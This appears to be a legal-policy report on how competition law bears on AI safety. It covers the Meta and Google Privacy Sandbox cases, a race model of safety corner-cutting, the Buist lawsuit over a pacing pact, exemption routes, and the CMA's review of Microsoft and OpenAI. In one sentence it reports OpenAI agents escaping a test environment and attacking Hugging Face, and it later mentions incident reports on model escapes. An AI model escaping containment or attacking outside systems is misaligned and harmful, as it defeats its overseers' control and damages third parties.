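The CJEU held that a competition authority could find a breach of the GDPR if it needed that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The authority has to decide whether a dominant company is hindering competition by methods that differ from normal competition, and a GDPR breach may be "a vital clue". The court observed that access to personal data had become a significant parameter of competition in the digital economy. If authorities had to ignore the rules on personal data, they would disregard how these markets work, and competition law would become less effective.

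The CJEU's ruling went less far than the Bundeskartellamt's decision. Brook and Eben (2023), in *Another Missed Opportunity*, point out that the German authority and the Düsseldorf court relied on German case law on unfair contract terms. Under that approach, once they had found terms that reflected market power and breached the GDPR, they saw no need to weigh the effects on competition separately. Under EU law, a GDPR breach is one circumstance among several in assessing abuse, not proof of it, and the CJEU did not say how much weight it carries.

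The judgment also limits a competition authority's role in data protection. According to the operative part, reproduced by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a competition authority may not depart from a data protection regulator's decision about the same or similar terms of use. If it doubts what such a decision covers, or if the regulator is still investigating, it must consult the regulator and may have to wait. It must also consult before finding a breach that no regulator has considered. If the regulator does not object or does not reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue.

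In *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding*, the Bundeskartellamt welcomed the ruling and said Meta had already taken an important step by introducing a new accounts centre where users could manage how its services combined their data. Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024. The ruling concerned a national authority, but van de Waerdt's commentary *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* argues that the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission.

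This judgment appeals to supporters of safety commitments because it might let competition authorities act on harms outside the market. If a statute required developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons before releasing them, a dominant developer that skipped the tests would save money and could launch months ahead of rivals that obeyed the law. An authority could argue that skipping the tests was not a normal method of competition, and an order to end the abuse would require the developer to run them. The authority would still be acting for rivals and customers, but bystanders would also be safer. No court has gone this far. Facebook's terms affected its own users, so the CJEU did not have to consider a rule that protects bystanders.

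### How privacy entered the Google settlement

The CMA's settlement with Google over the Chrome browser is the closest British precedent. It arose from Google's announcement in January 2020 that it would phase out third-party cookies within two years and replace them with new advertising tools, as part of a project called the Privacy Sandbox. A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from a different site, often that of an advertising company whose content appears on the page, and lets that company follow a person from one website to the next. Publishers and advertising companies that compete with Google depended on these cookies.

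Google said it wanted to make the web more private. But it collected a great deal of data through its own services, so it could keep targeting advertisements while its competitors lost their main means of doing so. After complaints from the Movement for an Open Web and others, the CMA opened an investigation in January 2021 into a suspected abuse of Google's likely dominant position in browsers. Privacy entered the case as Google's justification for a change that might harm its rivals.

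The CMA also treated privacy as an aspect of quality. Its *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) records concerns that rivals would lose the ability to track users, that Google would favour its own advertising business, and that Chrome's users might have little control over how the browser used their data. The CMA reasoned that some people want no tracking, while others will accept it in return for more relevant advertisements. Browsers were therefore likely to compete on how much control they gave users, and a browser maker facing effective competition would have a reason to give plenty. Firefox and Safari blocked third-party cookies by default but let users change the setting. Google had not decided whether Chrome would offer the same choice.

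For this argument, the CMA compared what Chrome's users might get with what a competitive market would probably give them. It did not need to show a breach of data protection law. An authority could make the same comparison for a given AI safety feature, provided that customers cared about it and rival developers offered it.

The CMA consulted twice on commitments Google offered, then accepted a final version on 11 February 2022, set to last six years. Google admitted no wrongdoing and the CMA made no finding on whether Google had broken the law, so no court tested the reasoning about user control.

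The CMA's *Google Commitments Offer* (2022) lists the factors Google had to consider in designing the new tools. The first is the effect on privacy and compliance with data protection principles. The others include competition, the effect on publishers and advertisers, users' experience and control, and technical feasibility. Google had to try to agree with the CMA on the design of any significant tests of the tools, give the CMA the results and publish those that mattered. Before removing third-party cookies, it had to give notice and wait at least 60 days, which the CMA could extend to 120. If the CMA still had competition concerns at the end of that period, it could resume its investigation. In *The path forward with the Privacy Sandbox*, Google also said it would apply the commitments worldwide.

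These terms would resemble a system of testing before release if they applied to AI models instead of advertising tools. They show that a competition authority can oversee a company's technical development while it is under way. But the tests measured how well the tools worked for advertising, and the waiting period was meant to give the CMA time to check for harm to competition.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, supplied the privacy expertise that the CMA lacked. The two authorities met jointly with Google and other companies. In November 2021 the ICO published an opinion setting out the data protection standards it expected of new online advertising technology, though it did not rule on Google's individual proposals, many of which were unfinished. The commitments required the CMA to consult the ICO before telling Google during the waiting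 period that competition concerns remained. The ICO (2022) welcomed the outcome and said consumers benefit when organisations consider data protection, privacy and competition together.

According to the CMA (2025), one clause in the settlement addressed an issue that had never been one of its competition concerns. The clause limited Google's freedom to change certain advertising policies in ways that would restrict customers' use of competing technologies. Google added it in response to comments from other companies, and the CMA accepted it because it gave more certainty to businesses developing alternatives. A supporter of safety commitments could cite this as evidence that a settlement may include a term the authority did not strictly need. The evidence is modest, because the clause still protected competitors in a closely related market and nobody asked a court whether it was lawful.

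### How the settlement ended

Google never removed the cookies. In July 2024 it announced that it would instead show Chrome users a prompt asking whether to restrict them. The ICO was unhappy that Google had given up on removal, as AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* reported. The CMA thought the prompt still raised competition concerns and began to discuss new commitments. In April 2025 Google dropped the prompt, and in May it asked the CMA to release it from the settlement.

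All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation, including publishers, advertising technology companies and trade associations, opposed releasing Google from its commitments. Several argued that Google could revive its plan once the CMA stopped monitoring it. The CMA replied that it could rely on Google's statements and could fine a company for giving it false or misleading information. It released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, a little over three and a half years into their six-year term. Google announced the same day that it was retiring several Privacy Sandbox tools.

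The CMA reasoned that its concerns had rested on Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, and no longer arose once Google abandoned the plan. The transparency duties ended too, because they had served the same purpose. One respondent, a publisher, suggested setting thresholds that would bring the commitments back, but the CMA said the law provided no means of doing this. If Google changed course again, the CMA would have to start a new investigation.

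The result helped companies that depended on cookies but did little for privacy, since the tracking that Google had once promised to curb could continue. The settlement governed only how Google would remove the cookies and did not require it to remove them. Once Google decided to keep them, the duty to consider privacy no longer applied to anything.

A safety promise in a competition settlement would face the same risk. Suppose a developer promised to test its models while it remained a cloud company's exclusive partner. If the partnership ended, the competition concern might disappear and the developer could ask the CMA to release it from the promise, even if its newest model was more dangerous than the last. Section 31A of the Competition Act then allows the CMA to keep the promise in force, but in Google's case the CMA decided that the burden of supervision was no longer justified.

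The case also shows that competition can conflict with another public interest. Removing the cookies might have improved privacy and harmed Google's rivals. In the CMA's 2024 *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, the UK, EU and US authorities promised to scrutinise any claim that making AI products work together means sacrificing privacy or security. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a dominant developer may use safety as an excuse to shut out its rivals, but sometimes the claim will be true.

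### Where there is no safety law to breach

The argument from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* works only if the company has broken a law. In that case, the GDPR defined unlawful processing, and data protection regulators could correct the Bundeskartellamt if it misread the rules. The UK has no such law on testing for the most severe kinds of misuse. A developer that ignores the white paper's non-statutory principles, or abandons a voluntary safety promise, has not necessarily broken any law. The government's AI Security Institute tests models and could advise the CMA, but its view that a model is dangerous would not have the legal effect of a regulator's decision under the GDPR.

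Other laws fill part of the gap. A developer that tells customers it has run safety tests when it has not may be making a misleading statement. If it fails to protect the personal data its model handles, it may be breaching data protection law. An authority investigating a dominant developer could treat either breach as a clue that the developer has abused its dominance. In the EU, the AI Act adds binding duties for the most capable models, so a competition authority there has more possible breaches to consider. UK courts may take account of the *Meta* judgment but need not follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU's legal order.

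The authority would also have to prove that the developer was dominant, which is hard while several companies are releasing leading models. It would then have to connect the breach to competition. Brook and Eben report that the Düsseldorf court did this in the Facebook case by reasoning that the company could not sensibly have insisted on unlawful data terms if competition had been working. That reasoning fails for Alder's pathogen tests, because a developer facing fierce competition might drop them too. The authority would instead have to argue that the developer had gained an unfair lead by breaking the law, which it could do only if the law required the tests.

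The quality argument does not depend on a breach. The Commission did not accuse LinkedIn of breaking data protection law, and the CMA based its concern about Chrome's users on what competing browsers offered. This makes the quality argument the more useful of the two in the UK today, but it protects only what customers value enough to influence their choice.

The Google settlement suggests a further, narrower use for safety terms. The CMA was supervising the redesign of a system that handled personal data, and the privacy criterion guarded against the perverse result of approving a version that was fair to rivals but breached data protection law. By the same logic, if the CMA one day required a developer to open its model to competitors, it could attach safeguards against misuse so that its own order did not create a danger. It would defend those safeguards as part of a sound competition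 remedy, and could impose them only where it already had grounds to order the developer to share its model.

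## The case that competition law obstructs safety, and the power to permit cooperation

A third group of writers sees competition law mainly as an obstacle to safety. In their view, rivalry pushes developers to cut testing, and the law stops them from agreeing to slow down together. If they are right, a competition authority's most useful power may be to permit agreements that would otherwise be illegal, because it could attach safety conditions to the permission.

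### How a race rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known mathematical version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the winner's chosen safety level. If the system is unsafe, disaster follows and every team gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

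Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.4. The follower will do so because its expected payoff is then almost 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by undercutting it and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

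Both teams would do better if they agreed on full safety. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower would be tempted to cheat, because it could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, with an expected payoff of almost 0.8. The agreement would therefore need to be enforced.

The model's results conflict with competition authorities' general preference for more rivals and closer ones. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. Adding teams can also raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. But the model doesn't support every kind of cooperation. Teams that know more about each other's capabilities may take greater risks, so an agreement to exchange progress reports could make the race more dangerous.

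The model makes the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything and that safety always slows development. In today's market, several developers sell competing AI models, and customers will pay for some kinds of safety. The model fits best where no customer will pay for the safety work, as with Alder's pathogen tests.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026), leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Companies have an interest in blaming competition for their own choices, and they can sometimes resist the pressure. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training in August 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But rivals can catch up while one company pauses, so supporters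 of a slowdown want an agreement.

### Why an agreement to slow down is legally dangerous

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider the justification.

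Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applied these rules to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger. Felstead found that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

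- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement to pause, a court may treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se.

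The companies therefore face a dilemma, because verification, notification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work but would also prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

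### The request for a waiver and *Buist v. Anthropic*

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

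According to the law firm Holland & Knight, companies could coordinate by agreeing on capability checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need specified safety certificates before further development. They could also agree to limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The firm advises that a court would view companies more favourably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

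Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They seek an injunction, treble damages and permission to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", but they do not claim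 that the safety concerns are fake.

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs present Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. This may be weak evidence of an agreement, because a chief executive can endorse slowing down without promising to limit anything, and a company can admit evaluators without delaying a model. The weeks of joint work could be more damaging, depending on what the companies discussed.

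The case is at an early stage. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether developers can lawfully engage in pacing.

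Developers now face one lawsuit for slowing down together and another for not stopping. In the second, four nonprofit organisations asked a California state court in November to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers more than harm to competition.

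### The reply: cartels are dangerous, and safety work is already lawful

Critics of the waiver fear that the largest developers would use it to protect themselves. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused them of wanting to form a cartel, as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). An opinion article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), makes the economic argument that a company that accepts a costly constraint gains an advantage if the government then imposes it on rivals that can less easily afford it. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

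Concentration may also be a danger itself. If three companies control the most capable systems and agree on how fast to improve them, they have a great deal of power over everyone else, and outsiders have fewer independent developers to compare them with when checking their claims. Companies that share one set of tests may all miss the same fault. The race model omits these risks because it covers only the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster.

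These are good reasons to design an agreement carefully, but they do not show that developers should race. A company can profit from a rule that also makes the public safer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei also arguing for regulation of every frontier developer in the United States, including those unwilling to cooperate. The article responds that such rules would hurt new entrants most. A size threshold could reduce that burden, though the largest companies would then have an interest in where the government set it.

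Current and former US officials cited in a law-firm article on Mondaq mostly doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that the current framework could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

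Their position is convincing for technical cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. A report that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards is similar information. But the 2014 statement did not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a pacing agreement would control. Khan's point about dangerous products is also incomplete, because liability after an accident may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

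Most of the outside antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often set anti-competitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to agencies weighing lost competition against benefits of a different kind.

Guidance would also leave the companies exposed to private lawsuits. Felstead argues that a statute requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Amodei has since moved in that direction. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines principles for legislation that include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

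### How UK and EU law treat the same agreement

UK and EU competition law is stricter than American law in one respect and more flexible in another. Article 101 and section 2 of the Competition Act both ban restrictive agreements, and both give as examples agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". A joint cap on training would fit that description almost exactly.

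An agreement can break these rules by its effect or by its object. A restriction "by object" is so likely to harm competition that the authority need not prove any effect. Good motives do not prevent this finding. In the *Beef Industry Development Society* case (2008), Irish beef processors agreed to cut excess capacity by about a quarter, with those that stayed in the industry compensating those that left. The Court of Justice held that this was a restriction by object even if the processors wanted to rescue an industry in crisis. They could rely on that aim only when seeking an exemption.

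The Commission's car-emissions decision of July 2021 applied the same prohibition to engineering choices. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, and more AdBlue generally means cleaner exhaust. Over five years, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group used technical meetings to agree on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills. The Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel.

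This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, as the companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers. The Commission reduced the fines partly because the decision was the first of its kind. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as standardising the shape of the AdBlue filler neck and jointly developing dosing software.

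An AI developer could argue that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas a pacing agreement would hold back one that might endanger it. That difference would matter for an exemption, but the decision leaves little doubt that an agreement on technical development alone can be a cartel. The decision is an even closer precedent for an agreement that limits safety work. If developers promised each other to test every model for four weeks and no longer, they would be restricting a protection for the public, as the carmakers did.

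### When an agreement qualifies for exemption

In the UK and the EU, even a restriction by object can in principle qualify for exemption, unlike an agreement that is illegal per se in the United States. Article 101(3) and section 9 of the Competition Act set almost the same four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The companies have to prove all four. They usually assess their own agreements, because the EU and the UK abolished the notification system in 2004.

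*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines proposals for cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law. One is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The paper finds tension between some proposals and competition law, but argues that companies could reduce it by designing their cooperation carefully.

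The most encouraging precedent is the Commission's 1999 exemption of an agreement between washing machine manufacturers. Through their trade association, CECED, they had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission calculated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. Buyers would also save on electricity, and the manufacturers would still compete on price and other features. The agreement removed products from sale for a public benefit, much as a joint release threshold for AI models would.

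A cap on training would face a harder test. Developers would have to explain how slowing technical development promotes progress, perhaps by arguing that a safer model is a better product. The requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits may be easier to meet than it looks. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow companies to count benefits to society if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the market, and a catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone, including a model's users.

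Measuring the benefit is harder. A cap might delay improvements worth £2 billion to UK users but reduce the risk of an accident that would cost them £1 trillion. If it lowered the probability of the accident by 0.5 percentage points, the expected benefit would be £5 billion and users would be better off. If it lowered the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit would be £1 billion and the cap would fail the test. Nobody can currently measure the change in probability well enough to choose between these figures.

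The developers could argue that an agreement is indispensable to the benefit because no company will slow down alone if its rivals will overtake it. An authority would then ask whether a looser arrangement, such as common tests with independent decisions, would do nearly as well. It would also ask how much competition remained on price, reliability and ease of use.

Developers might try to avoid the exemption test by relying on *Wouters* (2002). In that case, the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch rule that barred lawyers from partnerships with accountants, because the rule served the proper practice of law. But the Court confirmed in *European Superleague* (2023) that this exception does not cover restrictions by object, so it is unlikely to protect a cap on training.

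### How an authority could give permission

The CMA already has a model in its Green Agreements Guidance, published in October 2023, which explains how competitors can cooperate on environmental goals. For most environmental agreements, the benefits must go to consumers in the markets concerned. For agreements that combat climate change, the CMA will count benefits to all UK consumers, because of the scale of the threat and the UK's binding commitments to reduce emissions. Companies can bring a proposal to the CMA for informal guidance. The CMA does not expect to fine them later if they are open with it and deal with any concerns it raises. It has used this system to comment on proposals from the Fairtrade Foundation and the environmental charity WWF.

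The guidance does not cover AI safety, but the CMA could issue similar guidance that does. The reasoning behind the climate rule partly applies, since a catastrophic AI accident would also harm people far beyond the market. But developers have no equivalent of the UK's carbon targets to measure an agreement against, and the benefit of a safety agreement is much harder to quantify than a cut in carbon dioxide emissions.

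This route largely avoids the improper-purpose objection that weakens safety conditions in merger cases, because section 9 itself requires companies to show that their agreement brings benefits. If developers claim that their agreement will make models safer, the CMA can ask for evidence. Outside testing is an obvious way to provide it, so a commitment to admit evaluators would help to satisfy section 9. The CMA could not, however, use its guidance to demand unrelated promises.

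The business secretary could go further. On the CMA's recommendation, section 6 of the Competition Act allows the business secretary to exempt a whole category of agreements that are likely to meet the section 9 conditions, and to attach conditions to the exemption. Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 separately lets the business secretary exclude agreements from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". An exclusion does not have to meet the section 9 test, so the business secretary could justify it directly on safety grounds.

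Governments have used exclusion orders mainly for defence and emergencies. In March 2020 an order let supermarkets coordinate to keep food available during the pandemic, such as by sharing information about stocks. They had to notify the government of their agreements, and the order did not let them share information about prices or costs. A minister could define a lawful AI agreement in the same way, by its purpose, participants and safeguards. But the pandemic orders dealt with a crisis already under way. A rival could ask a court to decide whether the risk behind an AI order, which experts still dispute, is "compelling" enough to justify years of joint restraint.

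The Commission has no equivalent power to set Article 101 aside on grounds of public policy. It can issue guidance letters on novel questions, and in 2025 it issued one on a plan by port operators to buy electric equipment jointly. It can also formally declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but only under the ordinary legal tests. It received this power in 2004 and did not use it in the first twenty years.

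### Four agreements, from incident reports to a training cap

| Agreement | Legal risk in the UK and EU | Most plausible route |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low, if the reports are technical | Published guidance |
| Common safety tests | Low to moderate | Published guidance, or informal advice on a specific plan |
| Joint release thresholds | High | Individual exemption after detailed advice |
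| Joint cap on training | Very high | UK exclusion order, or legislation |

A report that a model escaped its test environment can help other developers fix the same weakness. But if the report also reveals commercial details, such as a March launch date, rivals can adjust their own plans. An authority could require companies to send reports through an independent body, which would remove launch dates, customer names and commercial plans. It could also require the body to send warnings to smaller developers, so that the largest companies did not keep them to themselves.

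Common tests resemble technical standards, which competition authorities usually accept if anyone can take part, the process is transparent and companies remain free to depart from the standard. The CMA could ask for independent evaluators and published methods. Given the car-emissions decision, it should also insist that the tests set only a minimum and that each developer may test for longer and advertise that it does. Giving evaluators access before release needs more care. An article in Lawfare identifies sharing unreleased models and proprietary safety research as a source of antitrust uncertainty in the United States. The risk is smaller if the evaluator sees the model but rival developers do not.

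A joint release threshold goes further because each company gives up a decision it would normally make alone. For example, developers might agree not to release any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon until they have fixed the problem. An authority could require that the threshold be tied to a specific danger and that an independent body decide whether a model has crossed it. The agreement should expire after a fixed period unless the evidence supports renewal, and it should let a developer release a repaired model without its rivals' consent. With these conditions, the agreement starts to resemble the one in the washing-machine case. A vague promise to hold back "very advanced" models would fail because companies could use it to delay any product that threatened them.

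A joint cap on training stops a company from building a model at all, whether or not the model would be dangerous, so it is the hardest of the four to justify as indispensable. The CMA could probably not protect it through informal guidance. If ministers excluded it from the prohibition, they could set the cap themselves, exempt small developers and require inspectors to verify the computing power used. They could also make the exclusion conditional on each participant admitting safety evaluators and reporting serious incidents.

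The power to permit cooperation gives an authority leverage only over developers that want to cooperate. A company that prefers to race needs no exemption, and it can weaken an agreement by staying out of it. In the race model, a follower close behind can force the leader to cut safety even if every other team has signed the agreement.

The companies could also still be sued. Informal guidance from the CMA does not bind a court, so customers could seek damages in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. A UK exclusion order would block claims under the UK prohibition, but not claims under EU or US law. The defendants in *Buist* would therefore gain little from UK permission while they faced a claim for treble damages in California.

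## Whether UK merger control reaches the partnerships

The CMA can accept promises, known as undertakings, in a merger review only if it has the power to review the deal. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it ruled on five AI partnerships and found that it lacked this power in four of them. It could review the fifth, Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, but saw no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition. So none of the five cases reached the stage at which the CMA could have accepted undertakings about safety or anything else.

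### What the CMA has to establish

Section 23 of the Enterprise Act sets three conditions for a relevant merger situation. First, two or more enterprises must cease to be distinct. Second, the deal must meet a threshold based on turnover or share of supply. Third, if the companies have already completed the deal, the CMA can refer it to phase 2 only within four months. In phase 1, the CMA need only believe that the deal is or may be a relevant merger situation.

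Enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or control, and UK law has three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which generally means more than half of the voting rights. The next is de facto control, which a company has if it can determine the other company's commercial policy without a majority. The lowest is material influence. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, the CMA generally assumes material influence above 25% of the shares, but may find it at 15% or, exceptionally, less. Board seats, contracts and loans can also confer it.

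A company creates a new merger situation when it moves up from one level to the next, but not when it gains more influence within the same level, however large the gain.

The deal must then meet one of three thresholds, which Parliament revised with effect from January 2025:

- **Turnover.** The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million. Before 2025 the figure was £70 million.
- **Share of supply.** The enterprises together supply or buy at least 25% of some type of goods or services in the UK, and the deal increases that share. At least one of them must have UK turnover above £10 million.
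- **Hybrid test.** One enterprise has a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a connection with the UK, such as customers there.

The hybrid test is new, and it does not require the companies to compete. Suppose a cloud provider with 35% of UK cloud services gains material influence over a developer whose UK sales are £5 million. The developer is too small for the turnover test. If the provider sells no AI models of its own, the two companies have no overlapping shares to add together under the share of supply test. The CMA would have struggled to review this deal before 2025, but it can now do so if the provider's UK turnover is high enough.

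The CMA has wide discretion over how it measures shares. The products it groups together do not have to form a market in the economic sense. The law firm Wiggin notes that the CMA may use value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, the number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature".

The time limit matters because UK merger control is voluntary. Mondaq's *What The Proposed Changes To UK Merger Rules Mean For Your Business* explains that companies generally do not have to notify the CMA before completing a deal, but that the CMA can call it in for up to four months after it completes or becomes public, whichever is later. This is a reasonable compromise for most takeovers, but it works less well for a young AI developer, whose importance may become clear only years after a larger company has invested in it.

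### Too late to review the 2019 investment

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, and took part in another funding round in October 2024. According to the CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft has had material influence over OpenAI since the 2019 investment. Microsoft acknowledged this during the inquiry.

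OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it sent a further submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used its potential levers. The CMA removed the details from the published decision because they were commercially confidential.

The staff who watch for mergers worth investigating had already considered the partnership twice. In 2019, when the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, they saw no reason to open a case. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new $10 billion agreement, which was ten times the size of its first investment. They again decided against an investigation, because Microsoft had probably been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019 and the new agreement had not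 changed Microsoft's legal level of control.

By the time the CMA wanted to act in 2023, the four-month period for reviewing Microsoft's acquisition of material influence over OpenAI had long passed. Starting earlier might not have helped, because OpenAI had no UK sales in 2019. It could not have met the turnover test, and it would have had little or no UK share of supply to combine with Microsoft's. The CMA may therefore have been unable to review the acquisition in either 2019 or 2023, through no mistake of its own.

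The only remaining route was to show that Microsoft had moved up to de facto control. The CMA thought this might have happened in November 2023.

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI was then a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit with a six-member board. Three members held senior posts at the company: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent.

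On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. On the evening of 19 November Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a public petition threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. On the morning of 21 November Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it.

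The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December. After reading the companies' internal documents, it concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft. During the crisis Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other executives, and had very little direct contact with the board. It heard about the proposed new directors through Altman, and its views were not decisive.

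The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, so that support may have been necessary. But for de facto control, Microsoft would have had to be able to determine the outcome, and its support was not enough by itself. The executives negotiated with the board, and the staff made the threat to leave credible. If the staff had preferred to stay without Altman, Microsoft's job offers would have achieved little.

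The threat arguably outlasted the crisis. A board that has seen most of its employees prepare to leave for one investor will probably consider that investor's wishes when it next makes a decision. This is consistent with the CMA's distinction, because such pressure is influence, perhaps a great deal of it, and becomes control only if the board no longer has a real choice.

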